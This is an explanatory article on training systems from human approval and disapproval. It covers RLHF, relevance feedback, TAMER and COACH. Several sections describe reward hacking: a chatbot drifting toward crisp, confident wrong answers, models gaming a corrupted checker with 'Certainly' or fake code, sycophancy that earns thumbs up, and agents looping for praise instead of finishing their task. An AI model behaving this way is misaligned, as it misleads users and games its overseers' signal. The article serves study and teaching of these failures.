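# Learning from mixed positive and negative human feedback, and the reward hacking it invites

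## What approval and disapproval tell a learning system

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's output and a training procedure changes the system to suit those judgements. The judgement is usually a small act, such as marking a document as relevant in a search, scolding a robot or pressing thumbs up in a chatbot. The main appeal of these methods is that feedback takes little effort to give. Politeness, safety and much else that people want from a chatbot have no single correct answer that someone could write down for the system to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to compose an ideal one. The drawback is that a thumbs up or thumbs down carries very little information about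 an answer, and a system trained hard enough to get approval can learn to produce answers that get it without being good.

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot whether baking soda can replace baking powder in a cake. Half the time, it gives a short, confident and wrong answer, saying that the two are interchangeable in equal amounts. Baking soda is roughly three times as strong and needs an acid to work. The other half, it gives the right quantity and mentions lemon juice. Only a few people press thumbs up or thumbs down. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a developer chat tool reacted to about 0.6% of turns. The company that runs the chatbot wants to use those few ratings to make the correct answer more common.

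### From judgements to an objective

The chatbot is called a policy. For each input x, here the question, it assigns a probability to every possible output y, and it answers by drawing one output from that distribution. Training shifts the probabilities toward outputs with a higher reward, a number that is larger for better outputs. Thumbs provide rewards only for the few answers that somebody rated. Developers therefore commonly train a second model, the reward model, on these human judgements to predict how a person would judge any output, and they use its score as the reward. Training raises this score, which is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the company wants, good baking advice.

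A policy that simply maximised the score could drift toward outputs unlike anything people had judged, where the reward model's predictions have little behind them. As a restraint, developers keep a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage of training, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. They measure the distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's probability; the KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the outputs the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give. The procedure then looks for the policy π that maximises

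E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over questions and the answers sampled from π, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and β, the KL coefficient, sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under this objective, in which an output's probability is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). If the reference model gives the two baking answers equally often and the reward model scores the correct one 1 and the wrong one 0, the best policy gives the correct answer about 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1. A low β turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, even when the scores are wrong. If the two scores were swapped, the best policy with β = 0.1 would give practically every user the spoon-for-spoon answer.

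The quantity 1/β thus measures optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure pushes outputs towards higher proxy reward. Selection alone can also create pressure. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from an unchanged policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure.

### What a judgement records and what it omits

Researchers divide explicit judgements into evaluative and comparative ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines an evaluative judgement as one that maps a single output to a number. The number may be a binary label of −1 or 1, such as a thumbs down or thumbs up, or a rating from 1 to 10. A comparative judgement ranks one output above another or marks them as equal.

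A binary label shows whether an answer meets a standard that the user never states. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) models this by giving every item a quality score and every user a private threshold. A user approves an item exactly when its score exceeds their threshold, so a lenient user may approve an answer that a strict user rejects, even though they agree on how good it is. One user's ratings only split the items into two groups. Two items in the same group stay unordered until they are rated by a user whose threshold lies between their scores, and the system cannot tell in advance who that will be. The paper proves that a near-perfect ranking of n items requires a number of users that grows as n², whereas sorting by comparison takes on the order of n log n questions. For a thousand items, that is about a million users versus ten thousand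 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The model assumes that everyone agrees on the order and nobody makes mistakes, so the whole difference comes from the hidden thresholds. Real comparisons also contain mistakes, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

With a paired preference, the same person applies the same standard to both outputs and the threshold drops out. The level drops out with it. Reward models for paired preferences commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

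σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons between answers to one question cannot show whether the answers were all excellent or all poor, however many comparisons a company collects. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey, points out that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be incorrect. If both baking answers treat soda and powder as the same thing, the more pleasantly worded one is still recorded as the better answer.

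In a graded judgement, an annotator marks which of two answers is better and by how much, for example on an eight-point scale. Lambert describes early work on language models that collected eight-point comparisons, then reduced each to a two-way signal before training the reward model. Reducing comparisons this way loses the strength of each preference, but *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that it can significantly improve the estimate of the underlying ranking.

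A thumbs up or down, a choice between answers, or a score doesn't include the reason for it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a test set built from the logs of a large Chinese assistant. Its negative cases fall into ten types of failure, the most common being excessive length, but users press the same button for all ten. A thumbs down on the baking answer may mean that the advice is wrong, that the answer is four paragraphs long, or that the reader has no lemon. The training procedure has to infer from many such ratings which feature of the answer to change.

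### Where approval and quality separate

People judge an answer with the knowledge they have at the time. A baker who asks for advice may rate the answer before the cake is in the oven, and probably wouldn't have asked if they knew enough to catch a mistake. They can still see the answer's surface features, which do sway people's judgments. Lambert lists the opening words, length and formatting among the known biases in preference data, along with sycophancy, the tendency of a system to affirm what a user believes at the expense of accuracy.

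*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they might lead users to form false beliefs about reality, or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions that were theirs to make. Among the conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than the baseline. The study measured potential rather than confirmed harm, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. Even so, nothing in those ratings would train a reward model to score such conversations lower.

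The users who rate answers are also an unrepresentative sample. Those with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to respond than those with middling ones, so the average rating reflects the answers that provoked a reaction rather than answers in general. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployment in which 34% of ratings were favourable, although an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. Dissatisfied users need only be nine or ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones to produce this gap. The 83% is itself a statistical estimate from Morandi and Viswanathan's earlier work, and the paper tests its correction method only on simulated ratings, with scores from the language model GPT-4 standing in for the truth.

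In the simulation, the raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used rough knowledge of how often users press each button missed by 4 to 13 points, while versions without that knowledge missed by 22 to 33. This agrees with a general result on missing data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) reports that when the chance of a rating depends on the rating itself, the observed ratings cannot determine the true average without assumptions about who doesn't give a rating.

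Silence has no fixed meaning. A user who closes the window without rating an answer may be satisfied, bored or busy with something else. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose users often gave no thumbs up when it asked a clarifying question and reacted only to the concrete answer that followed. The developers found that, as a result, a model trained to predict thumbs favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Counting silence as disapproval would penalise a clarifying question even when it made a good answer possible. Other behaviour is about as hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that a user who shares an answer may be pleased with it or may be preparing a complaint.

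### Random error, exploitable error and reward hacking

Some errors in feedback do little damage. Readers misclick, or press thumbs down because the cake failed for reasons of their own. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad answers that receive approval by mistake and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that receive disapproval by mistake. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, good answers earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average, bad answers earn ρ⁺, and the difference between them is

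1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If raters mistakenly reject 20% of good answers and approve 20% of bad ones, good answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 if raters made no mistakes. When the mistakes are random, they don't favour any particular kind of bad answer, so over enough judgements training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

The experimental evidence for this comes mostly from automatic checks, such as programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key, because experimenters know the correct answer and can introduce errors deliberately. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, a language model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after experimenters inverted the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a different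 model collapsed when experimenters inverted the rewards for 30%, well below the error rate at which the formula predicts failure.

A policy can exploit an error in the feedback when the error depends on a feature of the output that the policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect, again with an automatic checker. They trained language models to add decimal numbers and altered a correct checker so that it also approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, because almost every answer now earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the unaltered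 checker. When the checker instead wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format, so the errors only delayed learning.

Collapse could occur even when the altered checker approved very few wrong answers at the start of training. How often errors appear in a sample of early outputs is therefore a poor guide to their effect during optimisation. Misclicks on the baking question are random error, but a policy can exploit readers' general fondness for brief, confident replies because it can write that way on any subject.

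Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting a gap between that reward and the intended goal. It is usually defined as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, a definition that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces to Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Skalse and colleagues in 2022. Reward hacking doesn't require an intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including some that score highly by mistake.

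The term "reward hacking" also covers programs that pass a test suite without doing the job, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against combining these cases with the exploitation of a learned reward in a single rate. A programmer who notices a faulty test can often repair it. When the reward comes from human judgement, the defect may lie in what people can see or like to hear, and asking the same people for more judgements can reproduce it. The experiments with planted errors demonstrate a mechanism that is relevant to human feedback, but their percentages do not carry over.

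In the baking example, a few readers approve the spoon-for-spoon answer because it is crisp. The reward model, trained on their ratings, then scores crisp answers higher, both on baking and on subjects where nobody rated anything. Each update makes the policy more likely to give crisp answers. The policy begins to exploit the reward model by producing answers crisper than any reader has yet judged, which the reward model scores higher still.

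## Relevance feedback: moving a query toward liked items and away from disliked ones

The oldest worked-out method for learning from approval and disapproval together comes from document search. In relevance feedback, a person marks some search results as relevant and others as non-relevant, and the search engine revises the query and searches again. The engine changes only the query, so it can't generate a new document to please the person, as a chatbot can. J. J. Rocchio developed the method in a 1966 Harvard dissertation and republished it as *Relevance feedback in information retrieval* (1971), a chapter in a book on the experimental search system SMART.

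The method suits people who can recognise a useful document but can't easily describe it in advance. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, point out that most users don't know what a collection contains or how the engine works, so they struggle to write a good query. They recommend treating the first search as a trial run that finds a few useful items.

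### Rocchio's update

The engine represents every document and every query as a vector, a list of numbers. In Rocchio's time each number was the weight of a word or index term. To score a document, the engine multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the document and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product, and the documents with the highest scores come first. After the person has judged some results, the engine computes

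new query = a × old query + b × (mean of relevant items) − c × (mean of non-relevant items)

The weight a sets how much the original query counts, b how far it moves toward the liked items, and c how far it moves away from the disliked ones. Textbooks often use a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = 0.15.

Suppose a cook searches for "soda", and the vectors have only two coordinates, the first for baking and the second for drinks. The query is (0.6, 0.4). The cook marks two baking pages, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), as relevant and a page about lemonade, (0.1, 0.9), as non-relevant. The relevant pages average (0.8, 0.2), so the new query is

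(0.6, 0.4) + 0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) − 0.15 × (0.1, 0.9) = (1.185, 0.415).

Baking now makes up 74% of the query's total weight, up from 60%. This changes the ranking of pages the cook has never seen. A baking page at (0.8, 0.1) originally scored 0.52, just behind a drinks page at (0.3, 0.9) with 0.54. With the new query, the baking page scores 0.99 and the drinks page 0.73.

The update is also a step of gradient ascent, the basic operation in most modern machine learning. A gradient is the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. Here the quantity is

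J(q) = b × (mean score of liked items) − c × (mean score of disliked items).

Because the score is a dot product, raising one coordinate of the query raises a document's score by the size of the increase times the document's value in that coordinate. The gradient of J is therefore b × (mean of liked items) − c × (mean of disliked items), which is what Rocchio's formula adds to the old query when a = 1. If b and c are equal, J is the mean score of liked items minus the mean score of disliked items, multiplied by a step size.

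This gradient doesn't depend on the query, so further steps on the same judgements would move the query in the same direction forever. Gradient steps against disliked outputs in language models can also continue without a natural stopping point. With a = 1, Rocchio's result maximises J(q) minus half the squared distance from the old query. This penalty keeps the new query near the old one, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference model.

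### Why dislikes get less weight

Pages that answer a question tend to resemble one another, but pages can fail to answer it in many ways. A cook who searches for "soda" may get unwanted pages about lemonade, glassmaking and indigestion. The average of the liked pages describes what the cook wants, but the average of the disliked pages describes no particular topic. Hagen, Potthast and colleagues (2023) observe in their lecture notes, *Neural Information Retrieval*, that Rocchio's method works well when the relevant documents cluster and less well for topics with several facets.

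Disliked results also share much with the query, which is why the engine retrieved them, so subtracting them at full strength can erase part of the request. If the cook's engine used 0.75 for both b and c, the drinks coordinate would be −0.125. Engines normally set negative weights to zero, so the new query would ignore drinks, and a recipe for batter raised with soda water would get no credit for the soda water.

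Salton and Buckley tested this balance on six collections of 1,033 to 12,684 documents. They assumed that a user judged the first 15 results of each search, took those judgements from the collections' existing relevance labels, and ran one round of feedback. A revised query will rank the documents used to build it near the top, which doesn't help a user who has already read them, so they removed every document already judged before comparing the old query with the new one.

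Rocchio's formula worked better with b = 0.75 and c = 0.25 than with equal weights or no negative term, so dislikes helped when they counted for less than likes. In a comparison of two variants by Eleanor Ide, subtracting more non-relevant documents made the search worse, even though every judgement was correct. Both variants add up the relevant documents without averaging them, but the first subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant document and the second subtracts all of them. Averaged over five of the collections, the first variant improved precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) by 87% and the second by 68%. On a collection of aeronautics abstracts, the gains were 160% and 117%.

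The size of these gains depends partly on the tests. Collections with short queries improved most, presumably because feedback can add more to a short query. No live users took part, and Salton and Buckley note that, apart from some special-purpose applications, nobody had yet used the method on a large scale in an operational system. The web search engine Excite later offered full relevance feedback but withdrew it because few people used it.

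### When every result is wrong

When none of the first results is relevant, the person can only reject them, so Rocchio's formula has no liked result to move the query toward. Subtracting a rejected page on lemonade gives drinks less weight in the query, but that helps a page on glassmaking as much as a page on cakes.

In *Improve Retrieval Accuracy for Difficult Queries using Negative Feedback* (2007), Wang, Fang and Zhai proposed using such rejected documents to reorder the results the user hasn't yet seen. They compared several ways of doing so in *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback* (2008). Few searches in existing test collections had failed this badly, so the researchers adapted easier ones by sampling, which makes the evidence somewhat artificial. Methods based on language models, which in this older sense are probability distributions over words, generally did better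 than methods that subtract vectors.

Keeping several separate models of disliked content also helped. Such a system can rank a page lower if it resembles either the lemonade page or the glassmaking page, without averaging the two into a subject that neither is about. This fits the explanation for the small negative weight, which is that a rejection is informative about similar documents but much less so about where the good documents are.

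### Clicks and learned vectors

Many current search engines use dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns queries and documents into vectors whose coordinates no longer stand for particular words. Documents with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they share few words. The engine can still score documents by dot product, so Rocchio's formula applies unchanged.

Explicit judgements are scarce, so researchers often use clicks instead. CoRocchio, a recent version of the method, adds the vectors of clicked documents to the query and corrects for people's habit of clicking whatever comes first, but it has no negative term. In *Embedding Surgery*, Amendola, Mallia and Perego (2026) tested CoRocchio on 43 queries with three kinds of simulated user. They also tested their own method, which moves the documents instead of the query. It treats a click on a result as a preference for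 that result over the one just above it, and makes the smallest change to the two document vectors that reverses their order.

The measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. Without feedback, the engine scored 0.674.

| Simulated user | Chance of clicking a non-relevant result | Chance of clicking a highly relevant result | CoRocchio | Moving documents | Both |
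|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 0.799 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| Noisy | 20% | 80% | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| Near-random | 40% | 60% | 0.632 | 0.680 | 0.645 |

CoRocchio had 1,000 simulated interactions for each query, while the other method had 1,000 in total across all queries, which partly explains the other method's smaller gain from perfect clicks.

The near-random user still clicked highly relevant documents more often than non-relevant ones, yet CoRocchio made the results worse than no feedback. Random error should slow learning rather than reverse it, at least under the simple formula that compares the average rewards of good and bad answers. CoRocchio probably made the results worse because it has no negative term. When clicks fall almost evenly on good and bad results, the average of the clicked documents is roughly the average of what the engine had already retrieved,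 and CoRocchio moves the query toward it. Subtracting the unclicked documents would cancel much of what they share with the clicked ones, but it would also treat the lack of a click as disapproval.

Rocchio's update affects only the search it was made for, while changing the documents also affects other people's searches, because they use the same documents. Amendola and colleagues used assessors' judgements to correct the results for 169 queries, then looked at other queries that shared a relevant passage with them. With one of the neural networks, the related query improved in 54 cases and got slightly worse in one.

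### Feedback that nobody gave

Pseudo-relevance feedback uses no human judgement. The engine runs the original query, assumes that the highest-ranked documents are relevant, and revises the query as though a user had approved them. A good result therefore shows that the engine can extract more from its initial results, not that it has learned what a user wants. Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, notes that researchers have seldom tested directly whether a document's rank predicts how useful it is as feedback.

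In dense retrieval, assuming that the top-ranked documents are relevant can make results worse. Tu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this approach in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval*, using 14 sets of search tasks and three neural networks. When they blended the query's vector with those of its top five documents, average nDCG@10 fell with all three networks, from 0.549 to 0.505, from 0.523 to 0.478 and from 0.549 to 0.507. Another method also treated low-ranked documents as dislikes. It performed almost the same as a similar method that used only assumed likes, slightly worse in two cases and slightly better in one. Documents at the bottom of a list are already easy to tell apart from good ones, so perhaps there was little to learn from rejecting them.

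A language model can supply better material. In one common approach, the model writes several imaginary passages that might answer the query, and the engine uses their vectors in place of liked documents. The passages may contain errors, but they only have to resemble the documents the user needs. In another approach, the model grades the relevance of the retrieved documents, and the engine keeps the best.

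*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi and Lin, 2026) compared these sources on 13 sets of search tasks, using at most eight feedback documents each time. Imaginary passages alone gave the most improvement for the resources they used. Real documents helped most when they came from a strong first search. Results also depended on how the search engine used the feedback. Given identical feedback text, BM25, an older word-matching method, scored up to 8.5% higher than a dense retriever that had started with better results.

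These versions of Rocchio's formula have only a positive term. They also use the model's general knowledge in place of the searcher's judgement. A language model can infer that people who ask about soda in a recipe usually want baking advice, but it can't infer that a particular cook has already tried lemon juice and disliked the taste.

### A direction rather than a target

When a search engine averages a query with its feedback documents, it treats each document as a target position for the query. Tu and colleagues argue that a document should only indicate a direction. For example, a page about measuring baking soda supports moving the query toward quantities. The page has no information about acids, but that isn't a reason to move the query away from them.

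Their argument rests on a short piece of algebra. Let δ be the change to the query, u the direction that a feedback document supports (a vector of length 1), and ℓ the distance it suggests moving. Treating the document as a target means making the squared distance between δ and ℓu small, and that distance splits into two parts:

‖δ − ℓu‖² = (u·δ − ℓ)² + ‖δ − (u·δ)u‖²

The first part measures whether the query has moved far enough in the direction that the document supports. The second part, which Tu and colleagues drop, penalises movement in any other direction, even one that another feedback document supports.

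Suppose several documents support moving a query in directions at right angles to one another, each with confidence 1, and a penalty of strength 1 holds the query near its starting point. If two documents serve as targets, the query moves a third of the suggested distance in each direction. With ten, it moves an eleventh, because each target also pulls the query back from movement toward the other nine. If the documents serve only as directions, the query moves half the suggested distance in each, however many there are. Rocchio's average dilutes separate evidence in much the same way as targets do, since each of ten liked pages contributes a tenth of the mean.

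The practical gain is smaller than the algebra might suggest. Using the top five documents as feedback, the directional method raised nDCG@10 from 0.5492 to 0.5522 with one network and from 0.5231 to 0.5252 with another, and left a third practically unchanged at 0.549. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The method avoided the losses from plain averaging, partly because it also discounts feedback documents that disagree with one another. The gains were larger, between 0.02 and 0.03, with imaginary passages from a language model. The method as tested doesn't use disliked documents. The argument might apply more strongly to them, since a rejected page rarely shows which direction the query should move instead.

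### Liked images and dislike buttons

FABRIC, which von Rütte and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied relevance feedback to image generation. A person enters a description, marks some of the generated images as liked and others as disliked, and asks for more. The model generates an image by removing noise in steps. At each step it makes one prediction that uses the description and one that doesn't, then moves the image toward the first and away from the second. FABRIC feeds features of the liked images into the first prediction and features of the disliked images into the second, so the image moves toward what the person liked and away from what they disliked. The model's parameters stay fixed, as the documents do in Rocchio's method.

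The main tests simulated users automatically, for example with a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Scores rose over successive rounds, but the images became less varied. Because people could only react to pictures the model had already made, their feedback did little to widen the range of images it produced.

Recommender systems have the largest supply of explicit dislikes, though outsiders usually can't see what a platform does with them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one kind of feedback, which differed between groups, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube later recommended similar videos. Compared with the control group,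 a dislike prevented 12% of these recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%. Removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

Liu, Wu and Resnick found a very different figure in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to get rid of it. "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. These accounts gave a much clearer signal than a person who presses a button once and keeps watching related videos. The button can evidently work when used persistently, but Mozilla's figures are the better guide to what ordinary users get from it.

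### Query drift and unseen items

A query can move steadily away from what the person meant, a failure known as query drift. Pseudo-relevance feedback is especially prone to it because the engine assumes its top results are relevant, even when they aren't. Suppose the cook's collection contained only the two unseen pages from the earlier example, with the drinks page scoring 0.54 and the baking page 0.52. An engine that assumed the first result was relevant would add 0.75 × (0.3, 0.9) to the query and get (0.825, 1.075). The drinks page would then score 1.22 and the baking page 0.77. This single round would increase the drinks page's lead from 0.02 to 0.45, and another round would widen it further.

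Using more results doesn't fix this. When Tu and colleagues varied the number of feedback documents from one to twenty, plain averaging generally performed worse as the number rose, because documents further down the list were less likely to be relevant. Keeping the original query in the formula and limiting how far the query can move both reduce the damage. Real judgements help more, because a cook who rejects the drinks page stops the drift at once. But the query can still drift if all the liked pages happen to be about chocolate cake, since it will also move toward chocolate.

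People can also judge only what the engine shows them. Salton and Buckley's simulated users judged 15 documents from collections of thousands, and those in the click experiment examined 20. A page that calls baking soda "sodium bicarbonate" may answer the cook's question but never reach the first 15 results. More judgements on those results won't necessarily bring it closer, since they concern pages that the original wording already matched.

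Rocchio's formula leaves such a page out of both averages. Some of the probabilistic methods that Salton and Buckley tested instead treat every document not known to be relevant as non-relevant when estimating how common each word is. This does little harm in most searches, because nearly all of a large collection is irrelevant. But it treats the bicarbonate page as rejected, although the cook has never seen it.

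## Training an agent with live rewards and punishments

A person training a robot has to judge a sequence of actions, each of which affects what can happen next. In the simplest arrangement, the trainer watches a robot or a simulated character and presses one key for reward and another for punishment. The learning system, or agent, receives these as +1 and −1. Its policy takes in the agent's state, a description of its situation such as its square on a grid, and assigns probabilities to the possible actions.

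The designer chooses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, that sets how much the agent counts later rewards. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ to the power t. With γ = 0, it considers only the reaction to its next action, while with γ = 1, it counts later rewards in full.

When programmers write the rewards themselves, they rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2014) found in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that researchers working with human trainers had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9, or even 0. One group had used 0.99, but its system acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. Nobody had remarked on this pattern, though there was a good reason for it.

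### TAMER: predicting the trainer's reaction

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, sets the discount factor γ to 0. People take a moment to respond, and the agent may have acted again by then, so TAMER first divides the feedback from each key press among recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted it.

In one experiment, the agent moved every 0.8 seconds, and the program treated each press as equally likely to refer to any moment between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. If the trainer pressed reward 0.25 seconds into a new move, the possible moments covered the last 0.15 seconds of the previous move and the first 0.1 seconds of the new one. The previous move therefore got 60% of the reward and the new move got 40%.

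TAMER adds up the shares for each action and uses the total as that action's label. It then fits a regression, a model that predicts a number from examples, to these labels. This small reward model estimates what reward this trainer would give for any action in any state. Knox and Stone suggest giving recent examples more weight, because a trainer's standards may change during a session.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't plan, which makes learning much easier, but the trainer has to teach each step of the task. The reward model can represent which action to take in each state, but not the goal of those actions.

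The designer must also decide how to treat moves that get no feedback. In the grid experiments, the model updated after every move, so a move without feedback got a label of 0. If a trainer praised a correct move at first and later stopped, the move's predicted reward would fall toward zero. In an earlier experiment with a simulated car, the model updated only when the trainer pressed a key.

### COACH: praise that fades

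Trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. They may simply be tired, but *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people also judge an action against what they have come to expect from the learner. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and programmed its first two attempts to match. On the third attempt, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

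Participants gave the first step of this attempt an average of 9.8, on a scale from −50 to 50, when the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. They mildly praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized the same step otherwise. A reward model that predicts feedback from only the state and action, as TAMER's does, would treat this difference as noise.

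COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, interprets feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) minus V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose in that state. Suppose a correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The correct action has an advantage of 0.5 if the agent chooses it half the time, but only 0.05 if the agent chooses it 95% of the time. Praise that tracks the advantage should therefore fade as the agent improves, and an action that deserved praise when it was an improvement can later deserve criticism, once the agent has learned a better one.

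COACH uses the feedback f to change the policy's parameters θ directly, without training a reward model:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient is taken of the log probability of the agent's action. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, this update converges to a policy that no small change would improve. MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

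The dog experiment fits this account only roughly. Repeating a usual route has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it a clearly negative score when the dog had already been taking the "alright" route. They seem to have judged the dog both against its past behaviour and against a fixed idea of how it ought to walk.

TAMER and COACH both treat a key press as a complete judgment of an action, so neither adds up the feedback that the agent might receive later. Standard reinforcement learning does, and this can fail badly with human trainers.

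### Going in circles for praise

Suppose an agent is two steps from its goal, and the trainer gives it +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step back. The session ends when it arrives. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + γ. Stepping forward and back forever earns

1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, looping yields a total discounted reward of 1.0 and finishing yields 1.5, so an agent that maximises this total finishes. With γ = 0.9, looping yields 2.89 and finishing yields 1.9, so the agent never finishes. The best choice switches from finishing to looping at a γ of about 0.82.

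A bigger reward at the goal can make finishing worth more than looping, but the reward needed grows with γ. The final step would have to earn more than 2.1 with γ = 0.9, and more than about 25 with γ = 0.99. With γ = 1, the loop yields unlimited reward, so no reward at the goal is big enough. The trainer could also remove the loop by punishing a step back as strongly as she rewards a step forward.

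Trainers tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the simulated car, and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment and one had given equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game had given more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone named the resulting problem "positive circuits". If an agent can repeat a loop that earns more praise than punishment, and is sufficiently far-sighted, it may prefer the loop to the goal.

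They first tested this with the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Using 19 reward models, each fitted to one person's feedback, they trained new agents to maximise the predicted rewards under different discount factors (γ). All 19 agents with γ = 1 ended with the worst possible score, failing to reach the top within 400 steps, as did 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99. Many had driven well earlier in training. Yet every agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per attempt than its counterpart with γ = 0. This is reward hacking, since the proxy reward rose while the driving got worse.

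The trainers in that test were reacting to a short-sighted agent, and they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 online participants taught a simulated robot to find water on a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each participant trained an agent with one of five discount factors until it reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

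Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. The reported group sizes and significance tests imply that all 10 agents with γ = 0 reached the water five times, compared with 7 of 8 with γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 with γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 with γ = 1. The groups were small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants adjusted their feedback to the agent they were training. With γ = 0, everyone gave more reward than punishment, whereas with γ = 0.99 or 1 most people gave more punishment. One participant, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Despite this adjustment, 35 of the 42 reward models still contained at least one loop with a positive total, including half of the models from people who had mostly punished.

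### Making the task continue

An agent that reaches the goal can earn no more praise, which in effect penalizes it for finishing. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by treating the task as continuing. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and could keep earning rewards, which counted toward the value of finishing. In the two-step example with γ = 0.9, walking to the goal over and over is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, compared with 2.89 for looping.

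In a continuing task, general praise also stops distorting the agent's choices. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every reward, every course of action gains the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In a task that ends at the goal, the bonus favours whichever course of action takes longest, because the agent receives it more times.

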